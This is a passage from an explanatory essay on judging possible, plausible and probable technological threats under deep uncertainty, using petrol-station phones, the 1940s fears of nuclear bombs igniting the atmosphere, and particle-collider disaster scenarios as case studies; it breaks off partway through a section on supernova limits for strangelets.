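# Possible and Probable Threats from Technology, and How to Act When the Odds Are Unknown

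## What it means for a threat to be possible, plausible or probable

New technologies sometimes raise fears of a harm that nobody has observed. Since the 1940s, scientists and critics have described how nuclear weapons, particle colliders, engineered organisms and artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe, often long before anyone could say how likely it was. Governments, laboratories and companies still have to decide, without knowing whether to expect the catastrophe, whether to go on, go on with safeguards, or stop.

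A threat is possible if nothing we know rules out the technology causing the harm. It is plausible if there is also a specific mechanism that experts cannot easily dismiss, though nobody has put a probability on it. It is probable if there is enough evidence to give it a substantial probability. People use "could" and "may" for all three, so a listener often cannot tell which claim a speaker is making.

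### Kinds of possibility

Mobile phones at petrol pumps are a small example of the differences between possible, plausible and probable threats. Petrol stations in Britain and several other countries have told drivers not to use phones while refuelling, in case a spark ignites fuel vapour. *Mobile Phones and Service Stations* (Burgess, 2007) traces the ban to British safety officers who encountered the first bulky analogue phones in the late 1980s and had no research on phones to go on. The oil industry was then trying to remove every risk it could, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster of 1988.

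An event is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is logically possible for a phone to set fire to a petrol station, even if the phone has no battery or other source of energy. Because logical possibility excludes almost nothing, it is a poor guide to danger.

An event is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. A spark needs energy, so a phone with no battery cannot make one. Concawe, a research body of the European oil industry, notes that a charged phone, like almost any electrical equipment, can in theory make a spark strong enough to ignite petrol vapour. Refineries class phones as "naked lights" and either ban them or require a permit.

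Technical feasibility concerns what real devices can do under real conditions. Vapour leaving a fuel tank soon becomes too thin to burn, so a spark could ignite it only close to the car. According to the Petroleum Equipment Institute, an American trade body, many researchers have tried to ignite fuel vapour with a phone and failed. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, said in *Wireless Phones at Gas Stations* that a battery spark might do it "under very precise conditions" but knew of no documented case. For a technology that does not exist yet, feasibility is an open question because nobody can test it.

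A threat can become less plausible over time as well as more. In the late 1980s, it was arguably plausible that a mobile phone could start a fire at a petrol station. The threat had a definite mechanism, and nobody had yet done the tests that would let an expert dismiss it. Later tests made it implausible, and by 2004 a committee of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had concluded that phones "pose no petrol station hazard". The physics had not changed in the meantime, but the phones and the state of knowledge had.

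Fires caused by phones at petrol stations never became a probable threat. Richard Coates, a fire adviser at BP, investigated fires around the world that people had blamed on phones and found that static electricity from the human body had caused them. The Petroleum Equipment Institute has collected almost 200 reports of refuelling fires that appear to come from static, and none that it could attribute to a phone. Neither had an obvious reason to defend phones, so their findings carry more weight than a similar statement from the mobile industry's association, GSMA (2006), that it was unaware of any established link between phone signals and petrol station fires.

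Calling a threat "probable" also requires stating a period and a number of occasions. Suppose static starts a fire once in a hundred million refuellings. A driver can ignore that chance on any one visit, but a country with a billion refuellings a year should expect about ten fires a year.

The word "can" is also ambiguous. Sometimes it means that nature permits an event, and sometimes only that the speaker knows of nothing that rules it out. A safety officer who said in 1988 that a phone could start a fire meant only that he knew of no reason it couldn't, whereas an engineer who says the same after measuring the energy of a spark is stating a fact about phones. Listeners easily mistake the officer's kind of claim for the engineer's, and conclude that someone has shown the event can happen when in fact nobody has ruled it out. The definition of a possible threat given above uses the second,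 weaker sense of "can".

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Economists and philosophers have separate words for dangers with known probabilities and dangers without them. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With a risk, people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either from calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as in insurance. With an uncertainty, nobody can form such a group, because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

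John Maynard Keynes made nearly the same distinction. In a passage that Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022) quote, he did not count roulette as uncertain, but he did count the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead, and wrote of such things that "We simply do not know."

In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) applies the distinction to technology. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel can calculate the probability of every outcome, while an explorer entering an unexplored jungle knows that it holds tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and the jungle may also hold unknown dangerous species. Hansson thinks that decisions about new technology resemble the explorer's, and he coined the term "tuxedo syndrome" for the habit of analysing them as if they took place in a casino. Engineers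 can find the probability that an airbag will fail from past collisions of cars fitted with it. They cannot do this for a new design, and even after decades of nuclear power there have been too few severe reactor accidents to estimate a frequency for each type of reactor.

Not everyone accepts that the distinction matters for action. On the Bayesian view of rationality, a person should assign a probability to every statement, including statements about unique events, and treat all these probabilities alike. Knight conceded part of this, writing that someone who faces a single isolated case turns an opinion into a rough fraction and feels about it as about any other odds. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that no human being could maintain all these probabilities. People have to take most things for granted for the time being and reopen a question when there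 is reason to. Both sides can still agree to keep probabilities that come from counted cases apart from those that come from an expert's judgement, as Hansson also urges. New evidence could change a 2% estimate for a catastrophe without precedent much more than a 2% estimate for airbag failure.

Decision-makers often lack more than probabilities. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2004) uses "great uncertainty" for situations in which they also lack other information. They may not know what options they have, what consequences each option could have, whether they can rely on the experts, or how they value (or ought to value) the different outcomes. He places most questions about unbuilt technology in this category and stresses that the promised benefits are as uncertain as the feared harms. Enthusiasts and critics each tend to notice this uncertainty only in the other side's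 predictions.

Policy analysts have turned the same idea into a scale. Marchau and colleagues (2019), in a textbook on such decisions, describe four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance:

- At level 1 the future is clear enough that nobody needs to measure the doubt, as with the day of the rubbish collection.
- At level 2 the analyst can attach probabilities to the outcomes. Choosing a queue in a supermarket is their example.
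- At level 3 there are a few plausible futures but no probabilities for them. Someone who keeps an umbrella in the car has prepared for rain without forecasting it.
- At level 4 there are either many plausible futures (4a) or an unknown future, about which people know only that they do not know (4b).

Knight's risk is level 2, and deep uncertainty is level 4. Deep uncertainty can concern the outside events that affect a decision, the model of how the system responds, the outcomes, or the weights people give to the outcomes. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders "do not know or cannot agree on" the model, the probabilities or the values. A government therefore faces deep uncertainty when two groups of specialists give estimates a thousandfold apart, even if each group is confident in its own. Marchau and colleagues observe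 that more research often cannot reduce deep uncertainty in time, and they recommend plans that people can adapt as events unfold rather than plans that depend on a forecast.

### Expected loss

Where probabilities are available, the standard measure of a danger is its expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, summed over the possible outcomes:

Expected loss = (p₁ × L₁) + (p₂ × L₂) + … + (pₙ × Lₙ)

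The expected loss is the sum of each outcome's probability p multiplied by its loss L. Hansson gives the example of an operation with a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of a different accident that kills one. The expected loss is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths, which means that a hundred such operations would cause seven deaths on average.

Because expected losses can be added together, analysts can compare very different dangers on one scale, and a terrible accident may contribute little to the total. Hansson quotes a 1985 calculation for a reactor meltdown that would kill 50,000 people and has a probability of one in a hundred million per reactor-year. Its expected loss is 0.0005 deaths per reactor-year, or about 2% of the average health effects of reactor accidents, according to the same calculation.

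Critics object that expected loss leaves out things that matter. A 1 in 10 chance that ten people die and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a thousand people die both have an expected loss of one death, but many people think society should work harder to prevent the larger disaster. Expected loss also doesn't account for who bears the danger and who benefits from it. Hansson concludes that expected loss may measure the size of a risk but cannot determine whether the risk is acceptable.

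Under deep uncertainty, a more basic problem is that there is no agreed value for p in the formula. If a disaster would kill a million people and estimates of its probability run from one in a million to one in a hundred, the expected loss is between one death and ten thousand. Some decisions can still be made with a range this wide. A safeguard that costs almost nothing is worth having even at the bottom of the range, but whether an expensive one is worth having depends on which estimate the decision-maker believes.

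### False alarms and missed threats

People who must decide whether to act before they know if a threat is real can make two kinds of error. They can act against a harm that would never have come (a false alarm), or fail to act against one that does come (a missed threat). The two errors are rarely equally bad. A family that buys a smoke detector and never has a fire loses only the price of the detector, but a family that has a fire and no detector may lose their home or their lives.

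Suppose a loss of L has a known probability p, and a measure that costs C would fully prevent it. On average, the measure pays when p × L is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/L. If the measure costs £1 million and the loss would be £100 million, the threshold is 1%. If the measure prevents the loss only half the time, the threshold rises to 2%.

A threat therefore does not have to be probable to justify action. Suppose there are fifty separate threats, each with a 2% chance of causing the £100 million loss, and a fully effective measure against each. If the measures together cost £50 million, taking all of them is the better policy, because they prevent one £100 million loss on average. About forty-nine of the fifty threats will still be false alarms, so anyone who judges the policy by its number of false alarms will call it a failure.

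Scientists instead place the burden of proof on whoever claims that a phenomenon exists, which keeps unfounded claims out of accepted knowledge. Hansson argues that decisions about danger should not automatically follow this rule. Early evidence that a chemical harms people may be too weak for a textbook but strong enough to justify changing how factories use it. He gives the example of a revolver that he has opened, checked and found empty. He may say that he knows it is unloaded, but if someone points it at his head and asks permission to pull the trigger, he can sensibly refuse, because a mistake would now do far more harm even though the evidence is the same.

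Hansson also points out that lower standards of proof are hard to apply throughout science. A toxicologist who wanted to miss no possible mechanism of harm would have to take seriously every unproven metabolic pathway that such a mechanism could depend on, and then re-examine the underlying biochemistry. No one can redo all of science this way, so in practice people lower the standard in a few places and rely on ordinary knowledge elsewhere.

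False alarms can also do harm. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning against the production of polywater, a supposed new form of water, because it might convert all the natural water on Earth and end life. Researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist. Hansson notes that if they had obeyed the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and people might still believe in the substance. Burgess found that the story about phones at petrol stations drew attention away from static, the real cause of the fires, which drivers can largely avoid by not getting back into the car while the fuel is flowing. The precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action before science has established a serious harm, is one way to avoid missing real threats. Its critics cite false alarms like these as an argument against it.

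### The arithmetic of steps and paths

People who warn of a new danger usually describe a path, a sequence of events that leads from the technology to the disaster. A detailed path can persuade listeners that the disaster is likely, but it may show only that nobody has found a broken link. Suppose that the path has five steps, that all of them must happen, and that each has a 50% chance regardless of the others. The chance that the whole sequence occurs is

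0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03125, or about 3%.

If a disaster requires five steps, each as likely as a coin toss, it will fail to happen about 97 times in 100. A mere possibility argument, Hansson's term for one that goes straight from "this can lead to disaster" to "do not do it", leaves out this calculation.

The correction in the other direction is just as important. A disaster may have many possible paths and need only one of them. If there are ten independent paths of the kind just described, each fails with a probability of 0.96875, and the chance that all ten fail is 0.96875 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.73. The chance that at least one succeeds is

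1 − 0.96875¹⁰ ≈ 0.27, or about 27%.

A critic who shows that one scenario has only a 3% chance has said little about the total risk. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman applied this point to nuclear reactors and the human body in 1974, in a passage quoted in Farnam Street's *Mental Model*. A complex system fails if any essential component fails, so a system with many components can be likely to fail even when each component is unlikely to. A machine with a hundred essential parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, has about a 63% chance of failing.

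Both calculations assume independence, but real events are seldom independent. The probability of a sequence is the product of conditional probabilities: the chance of the first step, times the chance of the second given that the first has happened, and so on. If the first of the five steps has a 50% chance but makes each later one 90% likely, the chance of the whole path is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or about 33%, ten times the earlier figure. A step can also make later ones less likely. If the first step alarms people so much that they cut the chance of every later one to 20%, the total falls below 0.1%.

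Hansson illustrates dependence with a plant in which an accident happens only if two safety valves both fail. Each valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a year. If the failures were independent, the chance of both valves failing would be 1 in 250,000 per year, but bad maintenance or extreme heat may disable them together. If one failure in ten has such a shared cause, the chance of a double failure is about 1 in 5,000 per year, some fifty times higher than if the failures were independent.

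Eliezer Yudkowsky called the misuse of long chains of stages the "multiple-stage fallacy". In a passage quoted in jefftk's blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the first fault he gives is that people fail to imagine, at each stage, a world in which all the earlier stages have already happened. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using his initial beliefs, without asking what he would think of Trump once Trump had won the earlier ones.

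Cautious people are especially prone to this error. In Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that someone who refuses to call any stage very likely can push the apparent probability of anything towards zero. Ten stages at 80% each give about 11%, and splitting the same story into twenty stages at 80% gives about 1%, even though the threat itself has not changed. Multiplication is still valid, but the answer is only as good as the conditional probabilities, and a forecaster should check whether dividing the same story into fewer stages gives a similar result.

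Paths can also overlap. If the ten paths share their first four steps and differ only in the last, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 6%, because all ten usually fail together. For ten paths with a 3.125% chance each, the combined chance can range from 3.125%, if they always succeed or fail together, to 31.25%, if no two can happen at once. Someone who lists many scenarios has to show that they differ in substance.

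An estimate of an accident's probability can leave out causes that nobody thought of. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers often estimated the chance of a reactor accident by trying to diagram every chain of events that might cause one and adding up the probabilities. Hansson considers these diagrams useful for finding weak points but denies that they yield a total risk, because no method can identify all the chains in a complex system.

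### The unfamiliar and the vivid

People often misjudge new threats before they do any arithmetic, when they decide which possibilities to assign a probability to. The best-known warning about this comes from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and predicted most of Japan's diplomatic and military moves. But Wohlstetter showed that the signs of the attack were scattered among several agencies and mixed with signs of an advance southward or into Siberia.

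In his foreword, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes at length, Schelling blamed the analysis more than the warnings. Planners, he wrote, tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". He described the error as circular. A contingency that nobody has studied looks strange, what looks strange seems improbable, and what seems improbable does not appear to need study. Planners who reason this way never consult evidence about how likely the event is.

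He also observed that the attack was a long shot for Japan, but so was any war with the United States. Once Japan had decided on war, the attack no longer looked reckless. Its probability depended on whether Japan had chosen war, so an analyst who assumed peace would have rated it far too low.

Schelling warned against dismissing a threat because it is unfamiliar, but unfamiliarity is not evidence that a threat is probable either. Pearl Harbor is famous because the attack happened, and historians write few books about strange contingencies that planners ignored and that never occurred. Wohlstetter herself stressed the distorting effect of hindsight: once the outcome is known, readers easily pick out the true signals and forget the many misleading ones that surrounded them.

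In the same foreword, Schelling described the opposite fault, a "poverty of expectations" in which governments fix on a few dangers that are "familiar rather than likely". He thought budget hearings and public debate need vivid, oversimplified threats to focus on. Each fault can make the other worse, since attention given to a favourite danger is not available for a strange one. He also listed "the alarm that has gone off so often it has been disconnected" among the ingredients of surprise, since false alarms can lead people to miss a real threat.

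Psychologists have found a related error in individuals. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda who fit the stereotype of a feminist. Many people judged it more likely that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Fallacy Files' *The Conjunction Fallacy* attributes the mistake to how easy it is to imagine Linda as a feminist, and reports that training in statistics made little difference. Accounts of technological disaster invite the same mistake, because each added detail makes the scene easier to picture but can only lower the probability that everything in the account comes true.

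People can mistake a vivid threat for a likely one, as they have with mobile phones at petrol stations. One video shows a woman start to fill her car, get back in briefly, and then return to the pump, where flames leap up as she touches the nozzle. It spread widely online as proof that mobile phones cause explosions, although no phone is visible in it. Static electricity, which had built up on her body as she slid across the car seat, started the fire. In 2004, Burgess had interviewers ask 25 British cashiers why customers had to put their phones away. Seventeen mentioned the risk of fire from a phone, and none mentioned static.

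## Whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In July 1942, three years before the first nuclear explosion, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss how to build a nuclear bomb. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, Hans Bethe, who had worked out how the Sun gets its energy, and Edward Teller. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) also places Emil Konopinski, who later calculated the danger in detail, at the meeting. The immediate aim was a fission bomb, which releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. Teller was more interested in a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of a fission bomb would make light nuclei fuse. He asked whether heat that could start fusion in hydrogen could also start it in the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. A reaction that kept spreading would burn the whole atmosphere.

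In a 1991 interview that Horgan printed in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that Oppenheimer then "got quite excited" and went to see Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men talked at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan and concluded that they needed further experiments to be sure. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He recalled that this quickly convinced Teller, and also Oppenheimer once he was back.

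### Why the air does not keep burning

Atomic nuclei repel one another because they are positively charged. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse if they collide hard enough to overcome this repulsion. At lower speeds, they have only a small chance of fusing, by quantum tunnelling through the barrier it creates. Nuclei move faster in a hotter gas, so fusion becomes more frequent as the temperature rises. The reaction that worried the physicists most turns two nitrogen nuclei into one of magnesium and one of helium. It releases up to 17.7 MeV (million electronvolts), millions of times the energy of a typical chemical reaction between two molecules.

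Energy from fusion heats the surrounding air and could cause more fusion, but very hot air also loses energy. Its electrons have separated from their atoms, and they give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. These X-rays pass through the atmosphere and carry the energy away. The reaction can spread only if fusion heats each new region of air faster than radiation cools it.

Teller's disaster could happen only if air met this condition, whatever kind of bomb started it. A physicist who shows that air cannot meet the condition can dismiss the threat without guessing the probability of each step.

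Many scientists asked Bethe why air or water could not sustain fusion as stars do, and he answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Bethe, 1946). He explained that the Sun's core stays hot because radiation escapes from it very slowly, whereas a bomb heats a small volume that quickly loses its energy to the cold material around it. He put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about one million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would produce at least 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) times less heat than was lost.

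Bethe also used the stars as a check. They contain the same elements as air and water, and if those elements reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would have used them up or would shine much more brightly. He called this only supplementary evidence, because astronomers' figures for temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

### What the physicists knew in July 1945

When the first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke therefore think that the physicists could not have ruled out igniting the atmosphere, even though Bethe's estimates showed that the bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure.

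Bethe told Horgan that while watching the test he had worried only that the initiator, a component he had helped design, might not work. Enrico Fermi had offered bets on whether the bomb would set the air on fire, and Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. But James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, because the flash was so much longer and brighter than he had expected.

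Bethe was speaking 46 years later, and after a disaster fails to happen, people can easily remember having been certain that it wouldn't. In October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that a hydrogen bomb could not ignite the air and that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts before that test. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. Still, his letter and the missing measurements suggest that the case against ignition in July 1945 was strong but rested almost entirely on theory.

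### The 1946 report

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in August 1946, in a secret Los Alamos report called *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, or LA-602. Since they did not know the true rate of fusion, they decided to exaggerate the danger wherever they were uncertain:

- They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they touched. This gave each nucleus a target area of 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres), although most such collisions would probably do something else.
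- In one version of the calculation they kept this target area even for slow nuclei, as if the electrical repulsion did not exist. In another they reduced it at low energies, as quantum theory requires.
- They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 MeV and that all of this energy stayed where it was produced.

They then compared the energy gained from fusion with the energy lost to radiation and found that the losses were larger at every temperature. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". The factor shrank as the air got hotter. At around 10 MeV, which is over 100 billion degrees, it was only about two, meaning that the air lost energy about twice as fast as fusion supplied it.

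A factor of two is a small margin for the survival of life on Earth, especially when nobody had measured the fusion rate. The report's second argument was that no bomb could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, because the particles released by fusion would escape a smaller one before heating the air. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, which would release over a million times the energy of the Trinity bomb. Even then, the report estimated that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air in this way.

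The third defence was that a larger fireball would cool more efficiently. X-rays escaping through a large region of hot air would collide with fast electrons and take energy from them. This extra loss would stop the reaction within a distance that was short compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

The report nevertheless warned that some less simple form of burning might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might spread dangerous radioactivity around the world. It ended by recommending further work because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

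### The "three in a million" limit

In a popular version of the story, the scientists went ahead because the chance of destroying the world was slightly less than three in a million. This version comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. According to Buck, who had interviewed Compton, he had decided to stop the project if the calculated chance was higher than three in a million. She quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

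Bethe denied the story more than once. After another physicist repeated it in 1975, he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and, as quoted by Nautilus, that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000, he instead told the physicist Adrian Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head". The interview itself is also in doubt because, as Nautilus points out, many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

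Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thinks that Compton probably did say it. He knows of no attempt by Compton to correct the article, although it made him appear to have gambled with everyone's life. But Kent agrees with Bethe that no meaningful calculation could have produced the figure, since LA-602 contains neither a probability nor any result from which to derive one. Teller also used such numbers loosely. In an interview on Web of Stories, he said that later work had improved the assurance from "one in a million" to "one in many trillions". Both figures seem to express how sure he felt, and Compton's may have too.

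Whatever its origin, the limit is worth examining as a rule. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a chance of three in a million that all of them would die has an expected loss of

0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 ≈ 7,000 deaths.

A wartime government might accept 7,000 deaths to end a war that was killing millions, but this figure leaves out everyone who would have been born later. Most of the people at risk lived in countries that had no say in the project, and almost nobody knew of it. The reason for taking the risk had also changed. Compton supposedly compared the risk with a Nazi victory, but Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test and Japan was close to defeat, as Baum (2014) notes in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*.

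It is also unclear how the limit applies to repeated explosions. Baum counts more than 2,000 nuclear explosions since Trinity. If each had carried an independent chance of three in a million, the total would have come to about 0.6%. But the chances were not independent, because whether a bomb of a given size can ignite the air is a fixed fact of physics. Any probability a physicist assigned in 1945 would mostly have reflected ignorance of that fact. After one bomb failed to ignite the air, there was much less reason to fear others, unless they were far larger.

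### Castle Bravo

The United States tested a much larger bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, under the name Castle Bravo. Los Alamos, which designed it, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. A caption in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reprint of a 1950 article by Bethe gives the expected yield as 6 megatons. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

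The fuel was a compound of lithium and deuterium (heavy hydrogen). The designers relied on one form of lithium, lithium-6, which produces tritium when a neutron hits it, and tritium fuses easily with deuterium. They treated the other form, lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium in the bomb, as inert. But the bomb's fast neutrons also split lithium-7, which produced extra tritium and made the explosion much larger.

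*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into errors of theory, modelling and calculation. The Bravo error was a modelling error. The designers' general theory of nuclear reactions was sound, but their model left out an important reaction, so perfect arithmetic would not have corrected the estimate.

LA-602 could have failed in the same way, and it did leave out at least one reaction. Wiescher and Langanke point out that it does not cover how neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s, nuclear tests had roughly doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the conclusion about ignition, but LA-602 had not shown that in advance.

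The Bravo prediction was a best estimate, so leaving out one source of energy was enough to make it wrong. The ignition report instead gave an upper limit on the danger, and it used values that exaggerated the risk wherever a number was uncertain. To overturn its conclusion, a mistake would have had to be larger than all these exaggerations and the remaining safety margin combined.

The Bravo error was a factor of about 2.5. An underestimate that large in the fusion rate would have eliminated the report's safety factor of about two at 10 MeV, but it would have made almost no difference to Bethe's factor of 10²⁶ or to the need for a million Trinity bombs' worth of energy. The argument against ignition was therefore strong because no bomb could come near the dangerous temperature, but much weaker about what would happen if one did.

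### Measurements and recalculations

A wide safety margin protects against errors in the numbers used, but it may not cover a reaction left out of the calculation, whose effect could in principle be any size. Later work addressed both problems. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. Because of secrecy, nobody directly told the young experimenters why the government wanted the data. They found that fusion was less likely than LA-602 had assumed.

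In 1975, the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in the *Bulletin*, and the US government's energy research agency asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to check again. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975), the laboratory's reply, describes a computer simulation of a 375-megaton explosion in air, 25 times the yield of Castle Bravo. The physicists set the target area for energetic nitrogen collisions at five times the size of the nuclei and made the other reactions 10 to 1,000 times more likely than measured. The burning still died out after adding less than 2.5% to the explosion's energy. They also simulated a 500-megaton explosion in a sea with more than 100 times the real concentration of deuterium, and fusion in the water added about 0.006%.

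Batzel also gave an argument that does not depend on knowing every way nitrogen can burn. If all the nitrogen in a volume of air fused, the energy released would bring the air and its radiation to a common temperature of less than 1.5 keV, or about 17 million degrees. That is thousands of times lower than the temperatures at which LA-602 found its narrow margin, and the air would settle towards it much faster than the nitrogen could burn. An overlooked reaction like the one in lithium-7 might change how quickly nitrogen burned, but it could not increase the energy released by complete burning.

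In 1979, two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that the oceans could sustain a fusion explosion if they contained twenty times as much deuterium as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded about 50 megatons.

Batzel concluded that ignition was "completely impossible". Ord and colleagues would treat any such verdict as conditional on the argument being sound, and Castle Bravo is a good reason to do so. But the case against ignition no longer depends on one argument. The atmosphere could ignite only if the measured fusion rates, the simulations and the limit on the available energy were all badly wrong in the same direction, and the current explanation of stars were wrong too.

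## Whether particle colliders could destroy the Earth

A particle collider speeds up two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and crashes them head-on so that physicists can study what comes out. Two protons colliding in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the most powerful collider, release only about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, but they release it in a space far smaller than an atom. Each more powerful collider creates conditions that no earlier experiment has produced.

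In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. That July, *Scientific American* printed a letter about black holes at Brookhaven, with a reply from the physicist Frank Wilczek. He dismissed the danger from black holes but raised another, from a hypothetical kind of matter that he compared to "ice-9", a science-fiction substance that freezes an ocean on contact. As *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts, Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but questions spread through the media. The laboratory's director then asked a committee of four physicists, including Wilczek, to examine the danger.

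### Three feared outcomes

The committee's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, deals mostly with strange matter. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. Theorists have speculated that matter also containing many quarks of a third kind, strange, might be more stable. A small lump of it, a "strangelet", would be harmless if its charge were positive, because it would collect electrons and behave like an ordinary nucleus. A negative strangelet would attract nuclei, absorb them and grow. In the worst case it would sink to the centre of the Earth and convert the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

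Strange matter from a collider could destroy the Earth only if such matter were stable in bulk, if lumps small enough for a collider to make (strangelets) lasted long enough to grow, if their most stable form were negatively charged, and if a collision produced one. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last two. One obstacle to producing a strangelet is heat, because the collisions reach more than a trillion degrees and a strangelet would fall apart at tens of billions. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares the chance of making one to that of finding an ice cube in a furnace.

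Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

A collision might also squeeze matter into a microscopic black hole. Physicists expect it would evaporate at once by emitting Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this radiation directly. A black hole that failed to evaporate might settle inside the Earth and slowly swallow it. In 1999, making a black hole in a collider seemed impossible, because Jaffe and colleagues estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be at least 10²² times weaker than the nuclear force.

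### What cosmic rays have already tested

Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. They have struck the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years. If such collisions could start a disaster, one should have happened long ago. Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied this argument to vacuum decay in 1983. They estimated that there had been about 10⁴⁷ past collisions comparable to RHIC's near enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC's physicists expected to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of vacuum decay there below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

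Ellis and colleagues, who formed the safety group of the European laboratory CERN, made a similar calculation for the LHC. A cosmic ray needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match an LHC collision, because it hits a target at rest and much of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have hit the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over their planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun.

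The Earth's survival under cosmic rays is weak evidence about whether slow strangelets or black holes made in a collider would be dangerous. Anything a cosmic ray creates keeps moving at close to the speed of light, whereas two equal beams colliding head-on can leave their products almost at rest. A fast strangelet would probably break apart when it hit other nuclei, and a fast black hole with no electric charge could pass straight through the Earth.

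### A limit from exploding stars

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) considered natural collisions that resemble those in a collider. Two cosmic rays of similar energy occasionally meet head-on in space, and anything they create can be slow. Slow strangelets would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star. They would then consume the star, causing an explosion resembling a supernova. The number of supernovae therefore limits how often collisions can make dangerous strangelets.

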